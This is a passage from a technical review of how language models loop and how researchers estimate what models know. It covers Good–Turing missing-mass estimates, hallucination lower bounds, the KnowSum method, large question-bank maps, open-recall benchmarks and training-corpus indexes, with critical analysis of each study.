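Only Pythia is a funnel. All four Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters were funnels, and none of the three GPT-Neo models up to 2.7 billion was. The two larger GPT-Neo models reached the new-line token from more than half of the starts, more often than most of the Pythia models did, but rarely stayed on it. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the corpus determines where the sequences go and that something in the trained network determines whether they stay. Architecture alone doesn't explain the difference, because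 GPT-Neo is a transformer like Pythia, although RWKV and Mamba are not.

Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that this doesn't refute Li and colleagues, because they changed the training and measured the result, while the census only compares finished models. The families also differ in training schedule, data order and other choices. Pythia was the only funnel family trained on the Pile, so the comparison might reflect a peculiarity of Pythia.

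The test also differs greatly from ordinary writing. When the models were given the last 16 tokens instead of two, the endless repeats disappeared in four of six models, and putting nine tokens of text before the starting pair could change a model's class. Vera Zúñiga did not check whether funnels loop more when generating ordinary text. The census is therefore good evidence that two models with the same coverage can differ on a narrow measure of repetition, but weak evidence about the loops that users see.

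Pythia 410M was a funnel whether its developers trained it on the original Pile or on a version without near-duplicate documents. It repeated endlessly from 46% of starts with the original corpus and 43% with the deduplicated one. But the deduplicated corpus had only 207 billion tokens and training used about 300 billion, so the model saw much of the text twice. Vera Zúñiga also cites Hernandez and colleagues, who found that repeated data disproportionately damages induction heads, mainly within a certain range of repetition. Removing duplicates outside that range might make no difference.

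### Why reasoning models loop

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they loop more than most other recent models. Pipis and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors in learning. Their clearest evidence comes from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the output of a larger one, QwQ-32B. With greedy decoding on contest mathematics, the small model looped in 30% of its attempts and the larger one in 4%. If the small model had learned the larger one's probabilities perfectly, it would have looped just as rarely.

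One such error is repeating an easy step when the right one is hard to identify. In one attempt at a problem about pairs of letters, the student kept restating that each word was a sorted pair. When the researchers gave the same unfinished text to the teacher, it made progress. The prompt contained everything needed to solve the problem, so the student did not lack a fact about the subject.

A different error appeared in an artificial task where a small model had to search five paths from a junction for a goal. The training examples chose among the paths at random, so each should have had a probability of 20%. The model learned slightly uneven probabilities and tended to rank the same paths highest each time it returned to the junction. With greedy decoding, it kept trying those paths and reached the goal in only 44% of attempts, compared with about 99% under random sampling. Self-reinforcement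 doesn't fully explain this, because the model's second choice also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never selected it.

Pipis and colleagues also reproduced the growing confidence that Xu and colleagues measured. In the training data for an artificial task, they made one example in a thousand an endless loop. The model behaved almost normally at first, but once it had repeated the loop several times, its probability of continuing rose towards 1. A few pages of repeated text in a huge corpus might have the same effect. However, real reasoning is much more complicated than these tasks, and the researchers could only loosely identify the mechanisms in real models.

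*Circular Reasoning* (2026) compared 50 looping and 50 normal samples of reasoning and found that, shortly before repetition began, tokens associated with uncertain predictions received an unusually large share of the model's attention. This is compatible with the high confidence that Mahaut and Franzon measured, because a model could be uncertain before a loop and confident once inside it. The uncertainty could concern a missing fact or the next step of a calculation, and the repeated text wouldn't show which.

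### A test to separate the causes

A reader with an open model and its searchable training corpus could test these explanations together. They would write prompts in matched sets, such as "Write a short biography of the chemist" followed by Marie Curie, Ellen Gleditsch or the invented Sigrun Havelstrand, and search the corpus to confirm how much text covers each subject. The prompts should not ask for a fixed number of facts, because that would encourage padding.

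To test the main explanations, which predict different results, the reader would have the model continue every prompt under greedy decoding, top-p sampling and full sampling, and would also measure rep-2 in corpus documents of the same genre as each prompt. The genres would include repetitive ones, such as official annals, and more varied ones, such as letters.

| Main cause | Covered and uncovered subjects | Greedy decoding and full sampling | Repetitive and varied genres |
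|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | More loops on uncovered subjects | Sampling replaces loops with false claims | Little difference |
| Decoding | Little difference | Loops nearly disappear with sampling | Little difference |
| Training text | Little difference | Fewer loops with sampling | More loops in repetitive genres |

Changing the decoding method can't show by itself what caused a loop, since sampling reduces loops whatever started them. The most informative comparison is between covered and uncovered subjects in the same genre under the same decoding method. The useful measures are how many texts enter a loop and how soon, rather than how long each loop lasts, because self-reinforcement makes almost any loop long.

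Researchers have carried out parts of this test separately, but no published study appears to have combined all three. Ivgi and colleagues compared famous, obscure and invented subjects under several decoding settings, but did not measure how often the corpus mentioned each subject or how repetitive its text was. Li and colleagues measured repetition in the corpus and changed how models learned from it, but did not sort their prompts by coverage. Jung and Gonen checked that their invented names were missing from a searchable corpus, but measured false answers rather than loops.

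A stronger version of this test would train four small models, two on a full corpus and two on the same corpus without the documents about a random half of its subjects. In each pair, one model would train normally and the other with repeated words hidden, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues. If removing the documents increased loops only on the missing subjects, lack of coverage would be the cause. If those extra loops disappeared in the model trained with repeated words hidden, missing facts would trigger loops only in a model that had also learned to copy.

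## Estimating missing knowledge from items that appear once

Most of the tests so far need a particular subject to ask about, such as Ellen Gleditsch or an invented chemist. Statisticians have a method that estimates how much a sample is missing without identifying any of the missing items. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, and ecologists use it to estimate how many species a survey has overlooked. Researchers have applied it both to models' training text and to their answers.

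### The Good–Turing estimate

The method counts singletons, which are items that appear exactly once in a sample. If n₁ of the n items in a sample are singletons, then

missing mass ≈ n₁ / n.

The share of singletons in a sample approximates the missing mass, which is the chance that the next item will be new. Any item in the sample could have arrived last. It would then have been new only if no other item matched it, which is what makes it a singleton. The share of singletons is therefore the share of items that would have been new if they had arrived last, and the next item should be new about as often.

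Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 mentions of chemists' birthplaces from a corpus, and 2,000 of them state a fact that no other mention states. The estimate is 2,000 / 10,000 = 0.20, so about one in five further mentions should contain a new fact. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derive a limit on the error from earlier results. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimate is off by no more than

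1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/δ) / n).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.0001 + 2.42 × 0.0209, or about 0.051. The researcher can be 95% confident that the missing mass is between 0.15 and 0.25. A sample a hundred times as large would reduce the margin to 0.005. The margin holds however common or rare the individual facts are, as long as the mentions are independent draws from one source.

The missing mass is a probability, so it doesn't determine how many facts are missing. The sample would contain about 2,000 singletons if it lacked 2,000 facts that each make up one in 10,000 mentions, or if it lacked two million facts that each make up one in ten million. Counting the facts that appear twice would help distinguish these cases, since the researcher would expect about 1,000 in the first case and only one in the second.

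Real corpora don't consist of independent draws. If 50 websites copy an obituary, a fact that one person wrote down once will look common, and the estimate of missing knowledge will be too low. Matching exact wording causes the opposite error, because two wordings of one fact would count as two singletons. *Forking* (2026) applied the method to the words that follow each context in real training text. The estimates closely tracked how new continuations become rarer as a context becomes more frequent, but they were too low, possibly because documents repeat their own phrases, which turns would-be singletons into pairs.

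Estimating the probability of each item is harder than estimating the total probability of the missing ones. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) describes a proof that a version of the method does nearly as well as an estimator that knows all the probabilities but not which item each one belongs to. According to the paper, the method helps mainly with rare items, so users need to choose a count above which they use ordinary frequencies.

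### A minimum rate of hallucination

Kalai and Vempala used the singleton share of a training corpus to prove that some models must hallucinate. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One of their examples is who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why. The theorem excludes arithmetic because a model can learn its rules.

The proof assumes ideal training data, in which each document contains at most one such fact, every fact is true, and the documents are drawn independently from one source. It also assumes that false statements of the same kind greatly outnumber true ones, and that once the training data is known, every statement missing from it is equally likely to be true.

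The model must also be close to calibrated, in a sense that applies to whole statements and not to tokens. If a researcher collects all the statements to which a calibrated model gives a certain probability, their average probability in the source is the same. Miscalibration is the amount of probability that would have to move to make this true. With 99% confidence,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n.

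If the model is perfectly calibrated and there are a million false statements for every true one, the minimum for the 10,000 birthplace mentions is 0.20 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.07, or about 0.13. With 100 million mentions and the same singleton share, it would be almost exactly 0.20.

The singleton share of 0.20 means that about 20% of the source's output consists of facts missing from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It can't direct that probability to the true ones, and nearly all unseen statements are false, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. A model that only repeated facts from its training data would avoid this, but it would give no probability to anything new, so its miscalibration would be about 0.20.

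The theorem concerns text that a model generates without being asked a question. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about people's lunches state a fact that appears nowhere else, in which case a calibrated model would make up about half of the lunch posts it generates. Book and article titles usually appear in many places, so the theorem does not explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala suspect other causes for those, such as a model being too small to store all its training data.

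### Questions and "I don't know"

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that can decline to answer questions. In their version, each question has one correct answer chosen at random, like a person's birthday. Each training example is a question followed by either the correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate is the number of questions answered in exactly one training example, divided by the total number of examples.

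Their proof compares writing answers with judging them. Imagine a test made up half of correct answers and half of random wrong ones, in which the model accepts any answer whose probability is above a certain threshold. Suppose 20% of the questions concern birthdays missing from the training data. If the model rejects every date for these people, it misjudges 20% of the correct half, or 10% of the whole test. Accepting every date would misjudge about as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when it writes answers is at least about twice its error rate on this test, minus its miscalibration, which brings the figure back to 20%. In full, with 99% confidence,

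error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration.

E is the number of possible wrong answers, and N is the number of training examples. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is only 0.005. The third term is much larger than its counterpart in the earlier theorem. It is 0.90 with 10,000 examples, so the result guarantees nothing, but it falls to 0.015 with 100 million. At that size, a singleton rate of 0.20 implies an error rate of at least 0.18 for a calibrated model.

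The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not people. If a corpus has ten birthday mentions, eight for Einstein and one each for two obscure chemists, the singleton rate is 0.20 even though two of the three people are singletons. The theorem assumes that users ask about people as often as the corpus mentions them, so a user who asked only about obscure chemists could see a much higher error rate.

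Letting a model decline to answer doesn't remove the minimum error rate, because that minimum applies to models that imitate their training text. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its miscalibration would equal the share of training examples that give an answer. Ordinary training discourages this mismatch for the same reason it discourages false confidence. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Later training can teach a model to decline, although right-or-wrong grading discourages it from doing so.

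Neither theorem shows whether a model can tell which facts it lacks. To prove that their minimum can't be raised much, Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that comes close to it. The program keeps a list of every fact in its training data. It gives the singleton share of its probability to statements that aren't on the list and the rest to those that are. It has a perfect record of its coverage but still hallucinates at about the minimum rate, because it is designed to match the source, not to avoid falsehoods. A model with a high hallucination rate may therefore have a perfect internal signal of its coverage or none at all.

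The theorems also give only a minimum error rate. Real models make mistakes about facts that appear several times in their training data, and they can learn errors that the data contains. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the minimum could be lower for real text, for example if documents that contain several related facts help a model avoid mistakes.

### Changing the number of singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. Each training list gave an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. As the singleton share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false lists rose from about 0% to about 50%. This smaller rise is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration rose too.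 They also found that the strength of the relationship varied a lot between models, so the theorem does not give a model's actual hallucination rate.

They also fine-tuned small T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies, and again found fewer hallucinations when there were fewer singletons. To worsen calibration deliberately, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training on a dataset with 28% singletons. The smallest T5 model's hallucination rate fell by about 40%, with little change in its accuracy on direct questions. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. The repeated examples added no new facts, so two models can hallucinate at very different rates even when their training data covers the same subjects.

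Many real facts are also not arbitrary. For example, a model can guess a person's nationality from their name. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, adapt the theorem to subjects where some unseen statements are more plausible than others. If each plausible unseen statement had a 50% chance of being true, half of those a model produces should be true.

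To test this, they fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B to propose a material's chemical formula from its properties. They counted a combination of elements as a singleton if it appeared in only one training example. Models trained on more singletons correctly identified more materials that had entered a public database after the models' cutoffs. This trend remained in gpt-oss-20b when the researchers kept the number of distinct combinations fixed, so that number doesn't explain it. On unseen materials from the same period as the training data, both correct and false new formulas increased with the number of singletons. When gpt-oss-20b trained on the second stage of data three or five times, the relationship largely disappeared.

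These results make the singleton share a less direct guide to errors. It can indicate how often a calibrated model will make claims that are absent from its training data, but the share of those claims that are false depends on how predictable the subject is.

### Extrapolating from a model's answers

The same reasoning can apply to a model's answers instead of its training data. If a model names many theorems only once each in thousands of replies, it can probably name others it hasn't mentioned. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a method called KnowSum in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*.

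For theorems, they asked each model for 20 theorem names, repeating the same request up to 30,000 times. They discarded names they could not find in Wikipedia or two mathematical reference sites, and merged different names for the same theorem. They then counted how many theorems appeared once, twice, three times and so on, and used these counts to estimate how many new theorems would appear if they collected t times as many additional answers.

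For one more sample of the same size, the estimate is roughly the number of theorems seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, with smaller weights for higher counts. The subtraction makes sense because many theorems seen twice suggest that the sample has nearly exhausted the rare ones, as in the birthplace example. Li and colleagues set t to 100 and treat the result as an estimate of everything the model knows in that field. They summarise it as the seen knowledge ratio:

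seen knowledge ratio = seen / (seen + estimated unseen).

If a model has named 400 theorems and has an estimated 600 still to name, its ratio is 400 / 1,000 = 0.40. The table shows the results for theorems and for human diseases, which the researchers checked against a medical database. All nine models are now old.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Ratio | Diseases seen | Estimated total | Ratio |
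|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 0.59 | 589 | 1,096 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 0.82 | 523 | 706 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 0.84 | 1,777 | 7,564 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 0.78 | 1,374 | 3,002 | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 0.63 | 859 | 1,276 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 0.38 | 763 | 763 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 0.60 | 213 | 686 | 0.31 |
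| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 0.61 | 193 | 752 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 0.19 | 298 | 306 | 0.97 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the estimates change the ranking of models. GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. They also applied the method to medical search and question answering, where the ratios averaged about 0.25 and 0.13. For open-ended requests, such as inventing a dream job for a language model, most ratios were near 0.23.

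### How stable the estimates are

The researchers checked their method by hiding part of each sample and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were accurate, but they extrapolated to at most three times the observed data, while the published totals extrapolate to 100 times.

The formula becomes very sensitive at that distance. For most models, Li and colleagues used theorems seen up to eight times. Writing n₁ for the number of theorems seen once, n₂ for the number seen twice and so on, their formula then becomes

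unseen ≈ 7.7n₁ − 26.4n₂ + 52.4n₃ − 65.2n₄ + 52.0n₅ − 25.9n₆ + 7.4n₇ − 0.9n₈.

If GPT-4o had named one particular theorem three times instead of four, its estimate would rise by 52.4 + 65.2, or about 118 theorems. Its lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo is only 125, so the change in ranking is weak evidence that GPT-4o knows more theorems.

Some of the estimated totals are also impossible. The researchers estimated totals for all diseases in the database and for anatomical diseases, the subset that affects specific parts of the body. For Mistral 7B, they estimated 1,723 anatomical diseases but only 1,276 diseases overall. For DeepSeek-V3, they estimated 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical concepts, a category that includes theorems. The estimates for Gemini 1.5 Flash have the same problem.

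Li and colleagues chose a t of 100 partly because the estimates level off at around 80. But the estimates would level off however much a model knew, because the weights in the formula approach fixed values as t grows (8 for n₁, −28 for n₂ and so on).

The question-answering ratios seem to depend mostly on the highest count the formula includes. If every medical keyword had appeared exactly once, the formula would give a ratio of 0.15 with counts up to six, 0.12 with counts up to eight and 0.10 with counts up to ten. The published ratios match these values for eight of the nine models, including the two with a limit of six and the one with a limit of ten. An observer can therefore learn very little from these ratios about how much any of the models knows.

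### Whether a model's answers are a random sample

Even with a more stable formula, the method would need independent draws, and the items in a list are not independent. GPT-4o named the Pythagorean theorem 29,848 times in 30,000 lists, which is about 5.6% of its valid answers. Independent draws at that rate would have left the theorem out of about a third of the lists, but it was in nearly all of them. The 600,000 requested names therefore contain much less information than 600,000 independent draws would. Asking for one theorem at a time would remove this dependence, though a model might then give the same few famous names even more often.

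The counts also depend on the prompt and sampling settings. A higher temperature, sampling from the full probability distribution, clearer instructions and longer lists all increased both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. Li and colleagues chose the settings that revealed the most theorems, which is reasonable if the aim is to draw out as many as possible. But a model's stored knowledge doesn't change with its temperature, so the estimated total depends on the settings as well as on what the model knows.

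A model that gives varied lists can therefore appear to have more knowledge than one that gives consistent lists. The estimated total for DeepSeek-V3 is 241 theorems, compared with 1,331 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A model as large as DeepSeek-V3 is very unlikely to have learned so much less mathematics. It put the same famous theorems in almost every list, which left little room for others.

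Invented items can also inflate the estimate, because a model may produce a different false name each time, and each one then looks like a singleton. In the formula above, every false singleton that gets past the filter adds nearly nine items to the total, one seen and the rest unseen. Two of the most frequent "theorems" that the study's filter accepted from Mistral 7B were "List of Theorems" and "Theorem". The filter would also reject a real theorem that none of the three reference sites lists, so it can miss the obscure knowledge that the method is supposed to detect.

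Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, object more generally that the Good–Turing estimate, applied to a batch of a model's outputs, gives only the chance that the next output will differ from those in the batch. That output may be false, or researchers may already have found it in an earlier batch. If 200 of 1,000 outputs appear only once and 150 of those are false, the estimate is 20%, but only about 5% of further outputs would be both new to the batch and true.

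Checking needs to be more accurate as a search continues, because new true outputs become rarer while false ones may not. Suppose half of a model's outputs are false and a checker wrongly accepts 1% of those. The accepted false outputs then make up 0.5% of all outputs. This hardly matters early on, when perhaps 10% of outputs are new and true. But once that share falls to 0.2%, accepted false outputs outnumber new true ones by more than two to one.

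Li and colleagues acknowledge that naming a theorem is not the same as understanding it. They also did not compare their totals with a training corpus, so the estimates can't show whether a model fails to name a theorem because the theorem is missing from its corpus or because the prompt doesn't elicit it. Researchers could check the estimates directly with the invented diaries that Prato and colleagues used, by training a model on the diaries of a known number of people, asking it thousands of times to name a diarist, and comparing the estimated total with the true one.

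## Mapping coverage with question banks, open recall and corpus search

KnowSum and similar methods estimate a total for a whole field, such as theorems, but don't show which items a model lacks. To map coverage item by item, researchers ask the model a large bank of fixed questions, have it write down everything it can about a subject, or search the training corpus.

| Method | What it needs | What it measures | What it misses |
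|---|---|---|---|
| Question bank | Questions with known answers | Whether the model answers them correctly | Facts nobody asked about |
| Open recall | A list of subjects and reference texts about them | How much the model states, and how much of it is right | Facts the model could give but leaves out |
| Corpus search | A searchable copy of the corpus | How often names or phrases occur | Facts in other words, and whether the model learned them |

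Only a corpus search examines the training text. Question banks and open recall test a model's output, so a failure on either does not by itself show a gap in the corpus.

### A map of 791,060 facts

Aijaz and colleagues produced what is probably the largest question-bank map by having five open models each answer 1.58 million questions. GLM-5.2, which they did not test, wrote one question in Arabic and one in English for each of 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. The researchers called a fact known if at least six of a model's eight answers were correct, weak if two to five were, and unknown otherwise.

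Every model left most facts unknown, and a subject's popularity helped surprisingly little. Even for the most viewed tenth of subjects, every model left at least 58% of the facts unknown. Model size helped somewhat more. In Arabic, the share of known facts was 12.9% for Gemma 4 31B and 6.5% for the 12-billion-parameter version, but the larger model still left 83% unknown.

The researchers compared models by dividing the number of facts unknown to both by the number unknown to at least one. This overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for models from different families. For known facts, it was only 0.16 to 0.61. The paper's title describes this pattern as shared ignorance and private knowledge.

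Much of the difference arises because the unknown sets are so large. If two models each missed a random 90% of the facts, 81% of the facts would be missed by both and 99% by at least one, so their unknown sets would overlap by 0.81 / 0.99, or 0.82. Their known sets would overlap by only 0.01 / 0.19, or 0.05. Aijaz and colleagues calculated such chance levels for each pair of models. The actual overlap was 1.1 to 1.6 times the chance level for unknown facts and 5 to 12 times for known ones. The models therefore share far more known facts than chance would produce, so calling their knowledge "private" is misleading.

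A gap in the web text that all the developers used would explain the shared failures, but grading errors could also explain some of them. The grader looked for the stored answer in each reply, and an independent check found that it misjudged 5–13% of replies, mostly by rejecting correct ones. In a pilot, adding alternative names to the answer list raised the number of English facts counted as known from 6 to 30 out of 200. If the list still lacks a spelling that all five models use, they will all appear to have the same gap.

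### What the map cost

The whole project took 1,243 node-hours (a node is a computer with eight Nvidia H100 chips). Mapping Llama 3.1 8B took about 7 node-hours, while mapping each of the two models that reasoned before answering took 250 to 350.

One wrong answer is usually enough to identify an unknown fact. When a model's single answer was wrong, the fact was unknown by the eight-answer standard 91–97% of the time, 8 to 20 percentage points better than calling every fact unknown. Separating known from weak facts takes more answers. For facts in these two groups, a label based on one answer matched the eight-answer label only 57–79% of the time. The weak label is also unstable, even with eight answers. When the researchers repeated the test on about 5,000 facts, 98.9% of the unknown facts kept their label, compared with 59.6% of the weak ones.

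It is therefore more efficient to ask each question once and repeat only those that the model might know. For Gemma 4 12B, this cut the compute from 39 node-hours to 7. Aijaz and colleagues estimate that replacing the first answer with a probe would cut it to about 3, but they have not tested the probe on the full question bank.

A map of what an older model knows can also be a starting point for mapping a new one. When one model didn't know a fact, a model from another family didn't know it either 76 to 99% of the time, again 4 to 22 points better than assuming every fact is unknown.

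The paper's proposed use for such a map is less convincing. In a simulation, Gemma 4 12B answered an Arabic question only if a first attempt was correct, which reduced false answers from 90.3% of questions to 1.6%. But the simulation checked the first attempt against the stored answer. A real system could do that only for questions already in the bank, and for those it could give the stored answer instead.

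### Predicting known facts without asking

Another approach requires fewer questions: it tests a model on a small sample of facts and predicts whether the model knows the rest. *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this with sentence embeddings. A separate, smaller model converts each sentence into a vector, and sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors.

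The researchers took true statements from DBpedia and YAGO, two databases derived from Wikipedia, and asked each language model yes-or-no questions about whether they were true. They then used an embedding model to turn each statement into a vector, and fitted a weight to each number in the vectors to predict which statements the language model would judge correctly. After that, they could make predictions for new statements without asking the language model any more questions. The table shows results for Linq, one of the best embedding models in the study. The baseline always predicts the more common outcome.

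| Facts from | Language model | Baseline accuracy | Linq accuracy | Linq AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 91.1% | 0.85 |
| DBpedia | GPT-4o | 69.5% | 88.1% | 0.82 |
| DBpedia | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2% | 73.5% | 0.65 |
| YAGO | GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 68.6% | 0.83 |
| YAGO | GPT-4o | 51.2% | 60.3% | 0.64 |
| YAGO | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0% | 65.2% | 0.69 |

The method works well for GPT-4o-mini on DBpedia but does worse than the baseline for Llama on YAGO. Sharma and colleagues also report that it failed for Llama 3.3 70B, whose own answers were almost random. Yes-or-no questions add noise to the labels, because a model answering at random will still be right about half the time.

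A sentence vector contains no information about another model's training data, so the predictions presumably depend on the kind of fact. A developer could use them to learn that a model is weak on the birthplaces of chemists, for example. They would be much less useful for telling which chemists the model's corpus covers, because sentences that differ only in an obscure name should have similar vectors.

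### Asking a model for everything it knows

A fixed question bank can miss much of what a model knows, because someone has to think of each question. If the only questions about Ellen Gleditsch are on her birthplace and year of birth, a model that fails both will appear to know nothing about her, even if it could describe her research. A bank written from Wikipedia also leaves out anything Wikipedia omits.

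In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) avoid this by asking models to list all the facts they know about a subject. Their benchmark has 10,000 subjects, chosen at random from Wikipedia articles of reasonable length. For each subject, they collected the article and up to 20 other web documents. A language model extracted an average of 110 short reference facts per subject from this material, and a second one compared the tested model's statements with these sources.

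Precision is the share of the model's statements that the sources support. Recall is the share of the reference facts that the model's statements cover. If a model makes 20 statements about Gleditsch and the sources support 16, its precision is 0.80. If those statements cover 22 of 110 reference facts, its recall is 0.20.

To test the effect of popularity, Giordano and Razniewski sorted subjects into three groups by their number of Wikidata statements and sampled 200 from each.

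| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.387 |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.362 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.512 | 0.510 | 0.630 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.081 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.542 |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 recalled more of the reference facts for popular subjects, as expected if their training data covers those subjects better. But the prompt may have caused some of this difference, because it suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for a very popular subject and only 5 or 10 for a less popular one. In a separate test, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 20.7% with the lowest suggested numbers to 27.4% with higher ones. A prompt with no suggested numbers would test the effect of popularity more fairly.

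Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed below 0.09 in every group. But prompting it in two steps, first for relevant kinds of facts and then for each fact separately, raised its combined score for precision and recall from 0.114 to 0.198, so the standard prompt must have missed some of the model's knowledge.

Other results suggest that recall depends on how readily a model makes statements. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of 500 subjects and had a recall of 17.2%. With more reasoning, it returned only 15 empty lists and had a recall of 30.6%. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, which the researchers suspect resulted from safety training. An empty list is therefore weak evidence of a gap in the corpus.

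A full list doesn't prove coverage either. The researchers also asked about 100 subjects that they believed did not exist, such as the Valdora Strait. GPT-5.4 returned statements for 22 of them and Llama 4 Scout for 91, although the researchers had instructed the models to return an empty list for an unknown subject.

The reference collection is itself incomplete. In a check on 100 subjects, 20 web documents contained only 41% of the information in 200, so some statements that count against precision are probably true. Some reference facts are also poor. When the researchers submitted the reference facts to the checker as if a model had written them, it accepted 91% of those from Wikipedia but only 56% of those from other web pages, partly because some of the latter were off-topic.

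### How a corpus index works

Searching the corpus measures coverage without querying the model, but only a few developers publish their training data. The corpora are also too large to scan in full for every search. WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?") is a set of tools for computing counts over whole corpora and for finding documents through an index. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a faster way to count exact phrases of any length, using a suffix array.

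A suffix array lists every word position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the text "the cat saw the cat sleep", the six entries begin, in order, with "cat saw", "cat sleep", "saw", "sleep", "the cat saw" and "the cat sleep". All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so a program can count them by finding only the first and the last. "The cat" occupies the fifth and sixth entries, so its count is two.

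Because the list is sorted, each comparison rules out half of the remaining entries. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an index of the whole training corpus of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The corpus contains 7.4 trillion tokens, so finding one end of a phrase's range takes about 43 halvings (log₂ of 7.4 trillion is 42.8). The study counts each subject under all its known names and avoids counting overlapping names twice.

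*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses such an index to trace a model's output back to its training text. Barez and colleagues explain that the program finds the longest passage starting at each word of the output that also occurs in the corpus. It then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. In a short biography of Celine Dion, one match ends at "she won the 1988" and the next begins with "Eurovision Song Contest".

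These matches show that the corpus contains the same wording, but not that the model learned the fact from those documents. The two halves of the Eurovision sentence could come from different pages. A source that states the fact in other words would not match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) demonstrates this problem with code whose variables have been renamed. OLMoTrace was good at finding the source of very short snippets, but for snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another search method. Each renamed variable broke the match into shorter pieces that many documents shared.

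### Accuracy on rare subjects

Researchers can use counts from a corpus to test how much text a model needs to answer correctly. In the best-known early study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a question. Accuracy rose with the count, but larger models still did poorly on rare facts.

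*LUMOS*, a more recent study, tests OLMo 2 with four-option multiple-choice questions about frequent subjects and about subjects whose names appear exactly once in the training corpus. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest has an accuracy of k + (1 − k)/4. The last column uses this formula to estimate k for the rare subjects.

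| Parameters | Frequent subjects | Subjects appearing once | Estimated share known, appearing once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 86.5% | 53.6% | 38% |
| 13B | 87.7% | 60.9% | 48% |
| 32B | 92.2% | 68.2% | 58% |

This suggests that a model can learn something from a single mention, and that larger models benefit more. But the estimates are probably too high, because a model can often rule out wrong options without knowing the subject. The search also matched only exact names, so a subject with a count of one may appear elsewhere under another name.

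Smaller models seem to need more repetition. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that models with 163 million parameters could not reliably learn rare facts from ordinary text. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that when developers train a finished model further, a subject's frequency in the original training data is the best predictor of whether the model learns and keeps updated facts about it.

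A count of zero is harder to interpret. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares accuracy with how often a subject appears under any name and how often it appears under the name used in the question. It leaves out all cases with a count of zero, because the program that matches names to subjects may have missed some mentions. This is sensible, but it removes the cases that matter most for finding the limits of coverage.

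*LUMOS* does cover subjects missing from the corpus, by asking about events after OLMo 2's release. Even the 32-billion-parameter model answered only about 44% of these questions correctly. But to avoid leaks from the training data, the researchers had removed every question that any of the three models answered correctly in an open-ended version, which must have lowered the score.

They also asked the models whether their own answers were right. The largest model correctly judged 83.8% of its answers to academic questions covered by the corpus, but only 54.8% of its answers to questions about later events. The paper concludes that self-assessment collapses where the training data ends. But these figures don't establish that the model could recognise its mistakes even on covered subjects. It had answered 83.0% of the academic questions correctly, so it would have scored almost as well there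 by approving every answer. On the later events, it would have scored higher, at 56.4%, by rejecting every answer. The researchers acknowledge that they did not account for the balance of right and wrong answers.

### Covered words and uncovered facts

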